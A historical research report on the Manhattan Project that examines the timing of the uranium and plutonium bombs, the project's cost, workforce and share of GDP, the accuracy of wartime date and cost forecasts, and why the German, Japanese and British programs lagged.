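The timing of the plutonium bomb depended on both material and design. Plutonium began to arrive in quantity only in May 1945, so no design could have produced a bomb much before then. Los Alamos still had to work out how to shape the metal and make implosion reliable. It had scheduled the Trinity test for 4 July and held it on 16 July. If implosion had been ready in January, the test might have come a month or two earlier. A gun-type plutonium bomb would not necessarily have been ready sooner, because it would not have compressed the plutonium and so would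 have needed more of it.

### Was it good scheduling that both bombs finished together?

Ord writes that the project finished the first bomb of each type within three days of each other, despite the differences between the two routes, and thinks strict timetabling is the likely reason. But three days is the interval between the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombings. The first plutonium device exploded at Trinity three weeks before the uranium bomb was dropped on Hiroshima, which is still close for two such different routes.

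The uranium and plutonium routes finished close together partly because Groves and Oppenheimer kept moving people and money to whatever was furthest behind. They added thermal diffusion when the other uranium plants fell short, and moved most of Los Alamos to implosion once the uranium gun was on track. Both routes had also received full-scale approval in the same month and were intended for use in the same war.

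But the project often missed its strict deadlines. The racetracks ran months late despite Groves's deadline. In August 1944 he expected implosion bombs between April and June 1945 and a uranium bomb by 1 August, so he had not planned for the two to finish together. Without DuPont's extra tubes, the plutonium bomb could easily have come months after the uranium one. Good management probably explains why both were ready in the same year, but it was largely luck that they were finished within three weeks of each other.

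### How did the project save time?

Building before the research was finished probably saved the most time. Groves wrote that the project never had "the luxury of awaiting the proof of one step" before starting the next. The Army began buying land at Hanford about nine months before the Oak Ridge test reactor started up. If it had waited until then and nothing else had changed, Trinity would have been delayed until the spring of 1946.

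Skipping the pilot plant for electromagnetic separation saved less time, because workers had to find the faults in the full-size machines. But building and running a pilot plant would probably have taken longer than the four-month delay those faults caused.

Experienced project managers react "with distaste" when they hear how the project ran, according to a paper co-written by Lenfle and quoted in Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020). They learn to finish and check each phase before paying for the next, which is sensible when a mistake does more harm than a delay, but Groves had more to lose from a delay.

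Parallel approaches worked more like insurance. Economists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, popularized such approaches in the 1950s, and one of them used the atomic bomb as his example. In their version, managers start several approaches and keep the best one once they know more. Lenfle shows that after the summer of 1944, the Manhattan Project's leaders instead combined methods, added one they had rejected and shifted staff between them. He argues that this takes managers who can see the whole project and have the authority to change it.

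The uranium route did not make the first explosion come sooner, because Trinity used plutonium. A project that had built only the plutonium plants and Los Alamos might have tested a bomb on the same day, for about a third of the money. But nobody could have known that in 1942. Even in August 1944, Groves considered the uranium bomb more likely to succeed. If the Hanford reactors had failed or implosion had proved too hard, the project would have needed Oak Ridge to get any bomb in 1945.

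The higher supply priority Groves had obtained in September 1942 also helped, though it is hard to say how much. bbnotes' *Book Summaries*, an anonymous summary of Groves's memoir, reports one contractor's estimate that a higher rating would take three months off the same construction job. This is thin evidence, but the estimate is believable because shortages of electronic tubes and generators delayed the electromagnetic plant even after the rating improved.

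The project accepted waste to save time. It built heavy-water plants in case graphite failed as a moderator, and made and test-fired guns for a plutonium bomb design that it later abandoned. At Hanford, the Army settled landowners' claims out of court because lawsuits would have taken too long. Some spending that looked wasteful, such as DuPont's extra tubes, turned out to be essential.

### Insight and grind

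Ord divides the work into steps that need "insight" and steps that need "grind", though he acknowledges that many fall in between. Insight is sudden progress by very talented people, such as a theoretical breakthrough. Grind is steady progress that a project can make with a lot of money or less skilled labor.

The reactor's design is an example of insight. Within days in July 1939, Fermi and Szilard went from considering a uniform mixture of uranium and graphite to considering layers, and Szilard then thought of placing separate lumps of uranium in a lattice, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium. Enriching uranium was mostly grind. Implosion needed much more insight, and Ord doubts that the project could have finished it in time without von Neumann, Edward Teller and the explosives expert George Kistiakowsky.

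The distinction helps explain which work money could speed up. Groves could double the size of the electromagnetic plant by ordering more of the same equipment, but he could not buy more scientists of von Neumann's ability. Scientific work took only about 8 percent of the budget, yet scientists were among the project's scarcest resources. The best he and Oppenheimer could do was move the scientists they had to the hardest problem and let them try several solutions at once.

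Many of the worst delays came from engineering problems, such as getting a workable barrier, clean cooling oil and airtight aluminum cans for the uranium fuel. These problems required skilled engineers and repeated trials rather than new physics or more laborers. Money sped this work up by paying for more trials and by letting builders finish the rest of a plant while the engineers were still solving them.

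## How large was the project in money, workers and national output?

The United States spent about $1.8 billion on the atomic bomb up to August 1945, usually rounded to $2 billion. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, and its spending that year equaled about 0.4 percent of national output. Published totals vary, mainly because they count spending up to different dates.

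### What the totals include

Spending on the project reached $1.75 billion by the end of August 1945, including the civilian research before the Army took over. This is the sum of the monthly figures in Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson's official history, as reproduced in a reader's comment on Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). Ord adds $76 million for Project Silverplate, in which the Army Air Forces modified B-29 bombers and trained crews to drop the bombs, for a total of $1.83 billion.

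Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the cost at $1.89 billion, which excludes Silverplate but covers spending through the end of 1945. Gosling writes that Groves had spent about $2.2 billion "by the end of the war", but the monthly list reaches that amount only in December 1946. Ord's total is the best match for the cost of the bombs that the United States used in the war.

### Where the money went

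Hewlett and Anderson also divide the costs by site and separate "plant" from "operations". *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) sets out both breakdowns.

| Costs to the end of 1945 | Millions of dollars | Share of total | Part spent on plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, total | 1,188 | 63% | 74% |
| – Gaseous diffusion | 512 | 27% | 89% |
| – Electromagnetic separation | 478 | 25% | 63% |
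| – Headquarters and utilities | 156 | 8% | 65% |
| – Test reactor and laboratories | 27 | 1% | 44% |
| – Thermal diffusion | 16 | 1% | 68% |
| Hanford | 390 | 21% | 87% |
| Uranium, graphite and other materials | 103 | 5% | 20% |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% | 50% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% | 91% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% | 61% |
| Heavy-water plants | 27 | 1% | 59% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% | 73% |

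Ord's shares for Oak Ridge and Hanford are slightly lower, at 60 and 20 percent, because he includes Silverplate in the total.

More than four fifths of the money went to the two sites that made uranium-235 and plutonium. Wellerstein argues that the project was therefore more industrial production than scientific research. Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that there would have been no bomb without scientists, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

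Wellerstein thinks people remember the physics partly because the government could safely publish it. Physicists in many countries already knew the basic ideas, so Smyth's report could explain them. The government kept secret much of the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering, which were harder to work out and had taken most of the effort.

This corrects the popular picture, but a site with a small share of the budget could still be essential. Los Alamos cost less than a fifth as much as Hanford, yet it developed the implosion design, without which Hanford's plutonium would have been useless.

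The split between plant and operations also affects estimates of what a bomb cost. Hewlett and Anderson do not define either term. Wellerstein guesses that "plant" means construction and large one-time purchases, although it is odd that 91 percent of research spending falls under it. If he is roughly right, nearly three quarters of the money went into factories that could keep making bombs.

Brookings divides the total by the four bombs the project had produced, for an average of $5 billion each in 1996 dollars. The next bomb would have cost far less. Running steadily, Hanford needed 11 days to make enough plutonium for a bomb, and its operating costs to the end of 1945 were about $50 million. On 30 July 1945 Groves expected to have about a dozen bombs by the end of the year.

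### How many people worked on it?

The project's contractors employed 125,310 people at the peak, according to a once-secret Army report that Wellerstein found. That peak came 22 months after the Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District. The count omits several thousand military personnel, which may be why other accounts give a peak of up to 130,000.

Many more people worked on the project at some point. By the end of 1946 the contractors had hired about 610,000 people, and more than 560,000 had left. The Army's report has no running total for August 1945, so Wellerstein estimated one. He assumed that the contractors replaced about 17 percent of their workers every month, because that rate best reproduced the known number of hires. He then subtracted everyone hired after August 1945, which left about 485,000. The number of individuals may be somewhat lower, since anyone who left and came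 back would count twice.

Ord calculates that the work took about 220,000 person-years. Spread over 485,000 hires, that is an average of only five or six months each.

Turnover was worst in construction. In an average month a fifth of Hanford's construction workers left, and three times as many resigned as were dismissed. DuPont had to hire more than 94,000 people there to keep an average of 22,500 at work. At Oak Ridge, 17 percent of construction workers left each month, compared with 6.6 percent of the plants' operating staff.

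Of those who resigned from construction at Hanford, 26 percent said they were ill, 19 percent were moving elsewhere and 13 percent blamed the working conditions. Only 2 percent complained about wages.

Pay probably mattered more than those answers suggest. According to the Manhattan District's own history of its personnel work, electricians, steamfitters and other skilled workers began leaving Hanford in much greater numbers after DuPont cut the working week from 58 hours to 48 in August 1943, against Groves's advice. In September Groves ordered a 54-hour week. Turnover fell and recruiting improved, which the history attributes to the larger paychecks.

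The project also had to find these workers during a severe national labor shortage, and it couldn't tell them why their jobs were important because the work was secret. It relied on government priority as well as wages. When it needed 2,500 more electricians than it could recruit, the War Department arranged to borrow them from other employers for ninety days at a time. Officials could also release machinists to the project over the objections of employers who were doing urgent war work themselves. The payroll therefore understates how much the project took from the rest of the war effort.

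### What share of national output did it take?

The project took up a much smaller share of the economy than Niels Bohr's description of it suggests. He reportedly told Edward Teller that he had always said the bomb would mean turning the whole country into a factory, and that the Americans had done so.

Ord finds that 51 percent of the spending fell in 1944. Half of $1.83 billion is a little over $0.9 billion, and the monthly list gives $939.4 million for the year. The official estimate of gross domestic product (GDP) for 1944, in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product*, is $224.4 billion. The share is therefore

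$0.939 billion / $224.4 billion ≈ 0.0042, or 0.42 percent.

Elsewhere in his report, Ord puts the peak at about a two-thousandth of GDP, or 0.05 percent. That is about eight times too low and looks like a slip, because his detailed discussion of costs gives 0.4 percent.

The same calculation gives 0.17 percent for 1943 and 0.27 percent for 1945. Monthly spending peaked at $111 million in August 1944, and a full year at that rate would have taken 0.6 percent of GDP. Total spending up to August 1945 was about 0.8 percent of one year's GDP.

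In *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a comparison for the US Congress, Stine (2009) finds that spending on the Apollo program to land people on the Moon also peaked at 0.4 percent of GDP. Federal spending on energy research, which grew after the 1973 oil crisis, never exceeded 0.1 percent.

### How large it looks by other measures

| Measure | Size of the project |
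|---|---|
| Total cost, adjusted for inflation | $22 billion in 2008 dollars, or $30 billion in 2012 dollars |
| Total cost, as the same share of US output in 2024 | About $240 billion |
| Share of federal spending in the peak year | 1 percent |
| Share of US war spending, 1942–45 | 0.6 percent |
| Share of the labor force, June 1944 | 0.2 percent |
| Share of US electricity, August 1945 | 0.9 percent |

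The two inflation-adjusted figures differ mainly because they use different price indexes. Stine multiplies $2.2 billion by ten, using an index of prices across the whole economy. Wellerstein multiplies $1.89 billion by about sixteen, using an index of labor costs because most of the spending was on construction.

Even $30 billion is only an eighth of the $240 billion that the same share of output would have been in 2024, because the American economy has grown much faster than prices. An inflation-adjusted figure is useful for estimating what the same labor and materials would cost now. The share of output better shows how much a country gave up, so it is the fairer way to compare the project with a national effort today.

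The bomb was cheap compared with the rest of the war. The United States spent $296 billion on the war from 1942 to 1945, or about $200 million a day, so the bomb's $1.83 billion equalled about nine days of spending. Tanks cost $5.7 billion and clothing $5.3 billion. Building the B-29 bombers cost about $2.5 billion, excluding development, according to a rough calculation in the comments on Wellerstein's cost breakdown.

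The government could hide the project from most of Congress partly because the war budget was so large. In peacetime the same sum would have stood out, and the secret would have been much harder to keep. Roosevelt paid for the early work from discretionary funds after Bush warned him that defending a funding request before an appropriations committee would ruin the secrecy. Later the administration told a small group of congressional leaders about the project, and they approved the money and kept their colleagues quiet (Wellerstein 2013, *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*).

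The electricity figure is often badly wrong. Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who ran the Manhattan District under Groves, wrote in his autobiography that Oak Ridge used nearly one seventh of all the electricity generated in the United States. The National Park Service's *Oak Ridge Wayside* still repeats this. Reed, in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, checked it against wartime records. In August 1945, its busiest month, Oak Ridge used about 200 million kilowatt-hours, and the country generated about 22,700 million in an average month:

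200 / 22,700 ≈ 0.009, or 0.9 percent.

Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company that supplied Oak Ridge. The site could draw up to 310 megawatts, about an eighth of the Authority's 2,507-megawatt capacity.

Most of the power went to the electromagnetic plant. By the end of July 1945 it had used about 1.6 billion kilowatt-hours, roughly 100 times the energy the Hiroshima bomb released. But power from the Authority was cheap. Popp and colleagues put the plant's electricity bill through September 1945 at nearly $8 million, less than 2 percent of what the plant cost.

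### Scientists and the limits of money

None of these measures shows how hard it was to find scientists. The project never counted its scientists carefully, but the Atomic Heritage Foundation, which records the project's history, gave Ord an estimate of 6,000 to 10,000, a third to a half of them at Los Alamos. By that estimate, scientists were only 1 or 2 percent of everyone the project employed.

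The United States had an unusually large supply of scientists, because it had many well-funded universities and because Hitler had driven Jewish scientists out of Europe. But radar and other military projects needed scientists too. Ord thinks no country could have added many more elite scientists between the discovery of fission and the end of the war.

The Manhattan District's personnel staff thought many scientists asked for higher salaries than were justified, but paid them because the project could not succeed without these scientists. The staff also asked draft boards to defer young scientists' military service, and searched the Army for soldiers with scientific or technical training. By the time of the Hiroshima bombing, they had individually selected more than 3,600 of these soldiers.

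## When did people at the time expect a bomb, and how right were they?

Between 1941 and 1945, scientists and officials who predicted when the first American bomb would be ready mostly gave dates from the end of 1943 to late 1945. It exploded in July 1945. They were much worse at predicting the cost. The British estimate for a uranium plant was more than 40 times too low, and when Roosevelt approved full-scale construction, the program's leaders still expected to spend less than a quarter of the final cost.

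### Forecasts before the commitment

In 1939 even leading physicists doubted that anyone could build a bomb. According to Ord, Niels Bohr said it could never be done without turning the United States into "one huge factory". Fermi also thought a bomb was unlikely, and neither man gave a date.

Fermi was more hopeful about reactors. By May 1941 he gave even odds that a graphite pile would sustain a chain reaction. Compton included this estimate in his first review for the National Academy of Sciences. His committee considered a chain reaction in ordinary uranium, using one moderator or another, more likely than not. The members thought it might happen within 18 months, by mid-November 1942, if the work had enough support. Fermi's pile started on 2 December, about two weeks later.

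The same committee thought that bombs could hardly arrive before 1945. Even on optimistic assumptions, its members expected that separating enough uranium-235 would take three to five years. They thought a reactor might also make plutonium, and that a bomb could then in principle follow within a year of the first chain reaction, but they added "some years" for development because the material would be hazardous. They assumed a normal, high-pressure effort and thought delays were more likely than lucky shortcuts.

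This forecast was good, but partly by luck. The committee was still thinking of a bomb that ran on slow neutrons, which would have fizzled. It also gave only an earliest date, so a bomb in 1950 would have fitted the forecast just as well.

In July 1941 the MAUD Committee expected the material for a first bomb by the end of 1943, if no major unforeseen difficulty arose. Imperial Chemical Industries, a British chemical company, supplied that date after consulting an engineer at another firm. A separate adviser thought it would take one or two months to work out how to fire the two pieces of uranium together. Los Alamos took nearly two years to settle its gun design, but this did not delay the bomb because the uranium was not ready any sooner.

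Compton's third review, in November 1941, was less optimistic. The National Academy of Sciences committee expected bombs in significant quantity within three or four years "if all possible effort is spent on the program". That meant between November 1944 and November 1945, and all three wartime explosions happened in that period.

### Optimism in the spring of 1942

The forecasts became less accurate over the next few months, as the work sped up. On 9 March, Bush told the president that a bomb would apparently be more powerful than previously thought and would need less material (*Bush's Letter to Roosevelt*, 1942). He wrote that the time schedule was unchanged, and expected to choose the best production methods and start building plants by the next summer. According to Gosling, Bush thought a bomb was possible in 1944 if the government expedited the work, partly because Lawrence had made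 enriched samples with his electromagnetic method, which looked like a possible shortcut.

In May the program's leaders went further, informally predicting that six bombs might be ready by July 1944, and possibly by 1 January of that year, according to Hershberg's *Conant & the Bomb*. The first bomb came a year after the later date. In a June memo, Arthur Compton told Bush that American bombs were planned for 1944 and warned that Germany might have bombs in 1943.

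Nobody had yet built a production plant or started a reactor, so these predictions rested on laboratory results and calculations. In one of these calculations, Breit and Oppenheimer had recently estimated the critical mass at 5 kilograms, about a ninth of the true value for a bare sphere. A lower critical mass meant a plant of a given size could produce its first bomb sooner.

That May, Conant also reasoned that the Germans might be as much as a year ahead, since they had begun in 1939 with the same facts as everyone else and still had plenty of competent scientists. As Hershberg recounts, Conant warned that a three-month delay might be fatal, because a dozen bombs on England could make an invasion possible.

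### The engineers' review of December 1942

By the end of the year the program's leaders had become more cautious. In November they asked industrial engineers, led by the chemical engineer W. K. Lewis, to review the whole project as a manufacturing problem. The results went into the *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), which Bush sent to the government's top policy group on behalf of the Military Policy Committee, the board that oversaw the project.

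The committee now thought that an efficient bomb would need about 25 kilograms of material, up from 5 to 10 kilograms in June. Its members defined the event they were forecasting as production at a rate of one bomb a month, and gave three dates:

- before June 1944: a chance, "though an extremely small one"
- before January 1945: a somewhat better chance
- by the end of June 1945: a good chance

These chances depended on the project getting the highest priority for materials, equipment and workers. The committee wrote that without that priority, nobody could predict a date, and the delays might make the project not worth continuing for use in the war.

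The Trinity test took place 16 days after the last of the three dates, and the United States used two more bombs within the following four weeks. The committee's forecast is the most useful of the wartime forecasts because it gave a definite event, several dates and the conditions on which they depended. Numerical probabilities would have made it even more useful, since "a good chance" might mean 60 percent or 90 percent. The short delay does not show that the committee was wrong, because its members had not claimed to be certain. Bush was more clearly too optimistic about quantity when he told Roosevelt that the schedule called for enough material for six bombs in the first half of 1945.

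The engineers reported one numerical probability, the physicists' agreed estimate that uranium-235 was at least 95 percent likely to be explosive. The committee was less sure about plutonium and thought it would take about half a kilogram to find out. Both materials worked, but two successes are weak evidence about whether 95 percent was the right number.

Of the production methods, the engineers thought gaseous diffusion had the best overall chance of success, while reactors might give the earliest result. They considered the electromagnetic method impractical at its current capacity because producing a kilogram a day would take at least 22,000 units. Conant disagreed. According to Gosling, he had more faith in uranium than in plutonium and supported the electromagnetic method, the only one that might produce enough uranium for a bomb in 1944.

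The engineers were right that reactors might be quickest, since the first explosion used plutonium, which reactors produce. Conant was right to keep the electromagnetic method, which did the final enrichment of the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, but he was wrong to hope for a bomb in 1944.

### Groves's schedules

In August 1944 Groves expected implosion bombs between April and June 1945 and a uranium bomb by 1 August. By 23 April 1945, when he wrote *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, he had given up hope of having an implosion bomb in late spring and was basing his plans on the uranium gun. He still expected that bomb around 1 August, with a second before the end of the year and others about every sixty days after that. The United States dropped the first uranium bomb on 6 August.

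The last wartime forecast is dated the day after the bombing of Nagasaki. In a memo to the Army's chief of staff, Groves (1945) wrote that the next implosion bomb had been due for use in the first good weather after 24 August. Manufacturing had gone faster than planned, so he now expected it to be ready for the first suitable weather after 17 or 18 August, but the war ended before then.

### How accurate were the dates?

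The table measures each error from the latest date that the forecaster gave.

| Date made | Forecaster | Prediction | Confidence or condition | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1941 | Compton's committee | Chain reaction within 18 months | Better than even odds of success; 18 months "perhaps" | 2 December 1942 | 2 weeks late |
| May 1941 | Compton's committee | No bomb before 1945 | "Hardly"; normal high-pressure effort | July 1945 | None |
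| July 1941 | MAUD Committee | Material for a first bomb by the end of 1943 | No major unforeseen difficulty | July 1945 | About 1.5 years late |
| November 1941 | National Academy of Sciences | Bombs within three or four years | All possible effort | 3 years 8 months | None |
| March 1942 | Bush | A bomb in 1944 | Possible, if expedited | July 1945 | Over 6 months late |
| May 1942 | Program leaders | Six bombs by July 1944 | Informal; January 1944 possible | First bomb in July 1945 | Over 1 year late |
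| June 1942 | Compton | American bombs in 1944 | Planned date | July 1945 | Over 6 months late |
| June 1942 | Compton | German bombs in 1943 | If the Germans knew as much as the Americans | No German bomb | Never happened |
| December 1942 | Military Policy Committee | One bomb a month by the end of June 1945 | "Good chance", with highest priority | First bomb on 16 July 1945 | At least 2 weeks late |
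| August 1944 | Groves | Implosion bombs between April and June 1945 | Less likely to succeed than the uranium bomb | 16 July 1945 | 2 weeks late |
| August 1944 and April 1945 | Groves | Uranium bomb by about 1 August 1945 | No full-scale test needed | Used on 6 August 1945 | 5 days late at most |

None of these people expected the American bomb later than it came, and most of those who were wrong expected it too early. The errors were modest compared with the time involved. The MAUD Committee estimated about two and a half years, and the work took four, 1.6 times as long. The largest error in proportion was a May 1942 suggestion of bombs by January 1944, which allowed about half the time the first one took.

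The MAUD Committee's error also looks smaller if we count from the date a government approved full-scale plants. Roosevelt approved them on 28 December 1942, and the Trinity test followed two years and seven months later, close to the committee's estimate of two and a half years. Its members had warned that any considerable delay in deciding would delay the weapon by the same amount. But this only partly excuses the error, because American scientists spent the 17 months before Roosevelt's approval learning a great deal that the British did not know in July 1941, including how to make a chain reaction work.

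Once serious work began, forecasts became less accurate before they improved. The forecast of November 1941 was better than any made the following spring, when early successes encouraged the people running the research. Forecasts improved again after the engineers' review, and by 1944 they were off by days or weeks. Some of that improvement is automatic, because a forecaster with one year of work left has less room for error than one with four.

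The selection of forecasts also makes the forecasters look more accurate than they were. Most of them were judging whether a bomb could be ready for the war they were in, so somebody who expected it to take fifteen years had little reason to work out a schedule. And because the American project succeeded, every sensible date its leaders gave could turn out to be roughly right. Similar forecasts for a failed project would look much worse.

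### How accurate were the costs?

The outcomes in this table for individual plants are construction costs to the end of 1945, taken from Hewlett and Anderson's breakdown.

| Date made | Forecaster | Item | Forecast | Outcome | Outcome divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1941 | MAUD Committee | Plant making 1 kg of uranium-235 a day | $20 million | At least $870 million | 43 |
| July 1941 | MAUD Committee | Operating cost per bomb | $1.4 million | About $97 million | 70 |
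| November 1941 | National Academy of Sciences | Uranium separation plants | $50–100 million | At least $870 million | 9 to 17 |
| December 1942 | Military Policy Committee | Gaseous-diffusion plant | $150 million | About $456 million | 3.0 |
| December 1942 | Military Policy Committee | Plutonium plants | $100 million | About $339 million | 3.4 |
| December 1942 | Military Policy Committee | Heavy-water plants | $20 million | About $16 million | 0.8 |
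| December 1942 | Military Policy Committee | Entire program | $400 million | $1.83 billion | 4.6 |

Ord worked out the comparisons for the MAUD Committee's estimates. He describes its proposed plant as able to supply ten bombs a year, but the committee's own figure was three a month. The plant was meant to produce 1 kilogram of enriched uranium a day, about as much as the Americans were making by the end of the war. The committee expected more bombs from that amount because it thought each would need only about 11 kilograms. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms, so the Americans were making enough for one bomb every two months. They paid over 40 times the British estimate for roughly the same output of uranium.

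About half of that factor comes from the American decision to build several uranium plants. The British had planned to use gaseous diffusion alone. The American diffusion plant cost 23 times the British estimate to build, and it only partly enriched the uranium.

The comparison of operating costs is less reliable. Ord divided $291 million by three bombs, his rough count of what the plants could have produced by the end of 1945. Much of the difference between the British estimate and Ord's figure arises because the American bomb used five or six times as much uranium as the British had expected. Per kilogram of uranium, the British estimate was about 12 to 14 times too low, rather than 70 times.

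By December 1942, estimates for individual plants were much more accurate. Engineers expected reactors making 600 grams of plutonium a day to cost $100 million. Hanford's reactors could make about 570 grams a day when running steadily, but they cost 3.4 times the estimate. The estimate for the diffusion plant was further off than the ratio of actual to estimated cost suggests, because the $150 million was meant to pay for 4,600 stages producing bomb-grade uranium. The finished plant had only 2,892 stages and a lower enrichment target.

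The largest surprise was the electromagnetic plant, which is not in the table because the plans for it changed so much. The committee set aside $10 million for a small plant making 100 grams a day and said the plant would probably grow. Construction cost about $300 million. That increase accounts for about a fifth of the gap between $400 million and the final bill. The committee had warned that nobody could estimate the total "even approximately".

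### Why were the dates better than the costs?

Each new cost estimate was more accurate than the one before. They went from 43 times too low, to between 9 and 17 times, then to less than 5 times. But even the best cost estimate for the whole program was off by a larger factor than the worst prediction of when a bomb would be ready.

The date forecasts were more accurate than the cost forecasts mainly because the project's leaders spent money to protect the schedule, above all by paying for several production methods at once. With a fixed budget of $400 million, Groves would have had to drop methods or wait for results, and the bomb would have been late instead of over budget.

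Another reason is that the early estimates were for a smaller project than the one the Americans built. In June 1942 Bush proposed an $85 million plan in which, according to Reed, the gaseous diffusion plant was only pilot-scale. Six months later the Military Policy Committee explained a much higher figure by saying that a bomb needed more material and that it had hoped to narrow four production methods to one or two but had managed to drop only one.

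People who wanted the work to go ahead also had a reason to give low costs and early dates. Conant worried about this in late 1942, after he received conflicting estimates of how pure plutonium had to be. He reminded Arthur Compton of his duty to be honest even when the answer was discouraging. Hershberg quotes Conant's fear that history would show American scientists "lost their critical acumen" in the excitement of the work. Enthusiasm could easily have influenced which difficulties people thought to include, though there is no sign that anyone falsified an estimate.

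### Were the forecasts really plans?

Groves's date for the uranium bomb was largely a plan. He had promised the Joint Chiefs of Staff a bomb by 1 August 1945, and according to Gosling, it was clear by late 1944 that a gun-type uranium bomb was the way to meet that deadline. Groves could move workers, add plants and choose the more dependable design. Because he had so much control, his meeting the deadline is weak evidence that an outsider could have predicted the date.

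The December 1942 forecast was partly a request for money and priority. The committee's members told the president when they could probably have a bomb if he gave them both, and he did. If he had refused, their dates would have been wrong even though they had misjudged nothing about the bomb.

Control alone did not make a plan reliable, though. The same leaders had planned to have bombs in 1944, and Groves had aimed to have implosion ready by June 1945, but both dates slipped. Plans were most reliable when the remaining work was manufacturing that the project already knew how to do, as with the third implosion bomb, and least reliable when they depended on research.

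The same people also made forecasts about Germany's program, which they neither controlled nor had information about. In December 1942 the Military Policy Committee correctly thought it highly improbable that Germany could use a bomb in 1943. But it also thought Germany might be six months to a year ahead, although German officials had already decided not to expand their program. The committee admitted that it had very little information, and called its comparison of Germany and Japan "nearly pure speculation".

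### Did the skeptics misjudge the physics or the spending?

The skeptics were mostly right that a bomb would be very hard to build. Bohr expected that separating isotopes would require turning the country into "one huge factory." It did require industry on a huge scale, but the effort took only 0.4 percent of national output in the peak year. Bohr was speaking loosely, so it would be unfair to say he was wrong by a factor of 250. His mistake was to think the necessary effort was impossible when the United States could afford it.

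German officials made a similar mistake in 1942 by assuming that no other government would pay for a bomb. Wellerstein recounts that they decided one was beyond Germany's means. They judged the difficulty better than the Americans who were hoping for six bombs by the middle of 1944.

The doubts of 1939 and 1940 had more to do with physics. Until Frisch and Peierls considered fast neutrons in pure uranium-235, nobody had a sound reason to think a few kilograms would be enough for a bomb, so it was reasonable in 1939 to doubt the bomb on physical grounds. Skeptics in 1942 were mainly judging how much money and time it would take.

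The optimists also misjudged the spending, but in the opposite direction, which may have helped them. In an appendix to Compton's third review, the chemist George Kistiakowsky estimated the cost of matching a uranium bomb's damage with ordinary bombs. He assumed that a uranium bomb would equal 4,000 tons of TNT, which would take 1,000 bomber flights to deliver. At about $50,000 per flight, including lost aircraft and crews, the total came to $50 million, which he thought was the fair figure to compare with the cost of a uranium bomb.

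The Hiroshima bomb released the energy of about 13,000 tons of TNT, worth roughly $160 million by his method. The four bombs the project had produced by the end of 1945 cost an average of about $470 million each. If Bush had taken the true cost to Roosevelt in November 1941, the bomb would have looked like a poor bargain compared with more aircraft. Roosevelt might still have approved it, because he feared a German bomb and later bombs would be cheaper, but Bush would have had a much harder case to make.

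## Why did Germany, Japan and Britain not build a bomb during the war?

Germany and Japan never went beyond small research programs, and Britain moved its work into the American project. All five major powers started from the same published physics in 1939, and each set up a program to study fission. Ord calls this something of a natural experiment. The dates in the table come mainly from his report and from Reed's survey of wartime reactors.

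| Milestone | United States | Britain | Germany | Japan | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of state support | October 1939 | 1940 | April 1939 | April 1941 | 1939; cut back in 1941, revived in 1943 |
| Concept of a fast-neutron bomb | July 1941 | March 1940 | None worked out | None worked out | Yes, date uncertain |
| Idea of a plutonium bomb | May 1940 | Early 1941 | July 1940 | None known | 1943, through spying |
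| Neutron growth in a reactor experiment | Mid-1942 | Late 1940, tentative | May 1942 | None | None known |
| First critical reactor | 2 December 1942 | None at home; one in Canada, 5 September 1945 | None | None | 25 December 1946 |
| Peak staff | 125,000 | No reliable figure | Under 1,000 scientists | About 100 researchers | About 50 people in 1943 |
| Money | $1.8 billion | No reliable figure | 8–10 million marks ($3–4 million) | Under $80,000 for the navy's project at its start | No reliable figure |

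Germany's project was the first to get state support, and it was still roughly level with the American one in the spring of 1942. Britain had a sound concept for a bomb more than a year before the United States did. Both countries fell behind once the United States began spending on an industrial scale.

### Germany's early start

Two groups of German scientists alerted the government to fission in April 1939. Georg Joos, a physicist at Göttingen, wrote to the education ministry after hearing his colleague Wilhelm Hanle lecture on the subject. Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, chemists in Hamburg, told the War Office that nuclear physics could lead to very powerful explosives. When the war began, the Army took over the ministry's program and its uranium, as well as the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin. It recruited Heisenberg to work out the theory of chain reactions. The scientists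 became known as the Uranium Club.

Heisenberg and Robert Döpel built a reactor experiment in Leipzig from layers of uranium powder and heavy water inside an aluminum sphere. In May 1942 they detected more neutrons leaving the sphere than the source at its center supplied. Fermi's group in Chicago got a comparable result a few weeks later, when it calculated that *k* would be 1.004 in an infinitely large pile of its latest design. Popp and colleagues therefore think that the two reactor programs ran roughly in parallel until the middle of 1942.

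But the Americans already had far more material. The Leipzig sphere held about 140 kilograms of heavy water and 570 kilograms of uranium, while Fermi's pile contained about 32 tons of graphite. By December, Fermi had more than 350 tons of graphite and about 40 tons of uranium metal and oxide. Germany produced less than 14 tons of uranium metal during the whole war. The Leipzig experiment ended in June 1942, when hydrogen formed in the surrounding water and exploded.

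### Why heavy water held the Germans back

Heisenberg and Döpel estimated that a chain reaction would take about 10 tons of uranium metal and 5 tons of heavy water. The heavy water was harder to get. It came from a plant in occupied Norway that made it as a by-product of fertilizer production and at first produced only 10 kilograms a month. Harteck's improvements eventually raised output to 180 kilograms a month. Even at that rate, 5 tons would have taken 28 months, and Allied commandos and bombers repeatedly interrupted production.

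The first American heavy-water reactor started in May 1944 with about 2.5 tons of uranium and 6.3 tons of heavy water. Germany made more than enough uranium metal for a reactor like that, but its last experiment, in early 1945, had only about 1.5 tons of heavy water.

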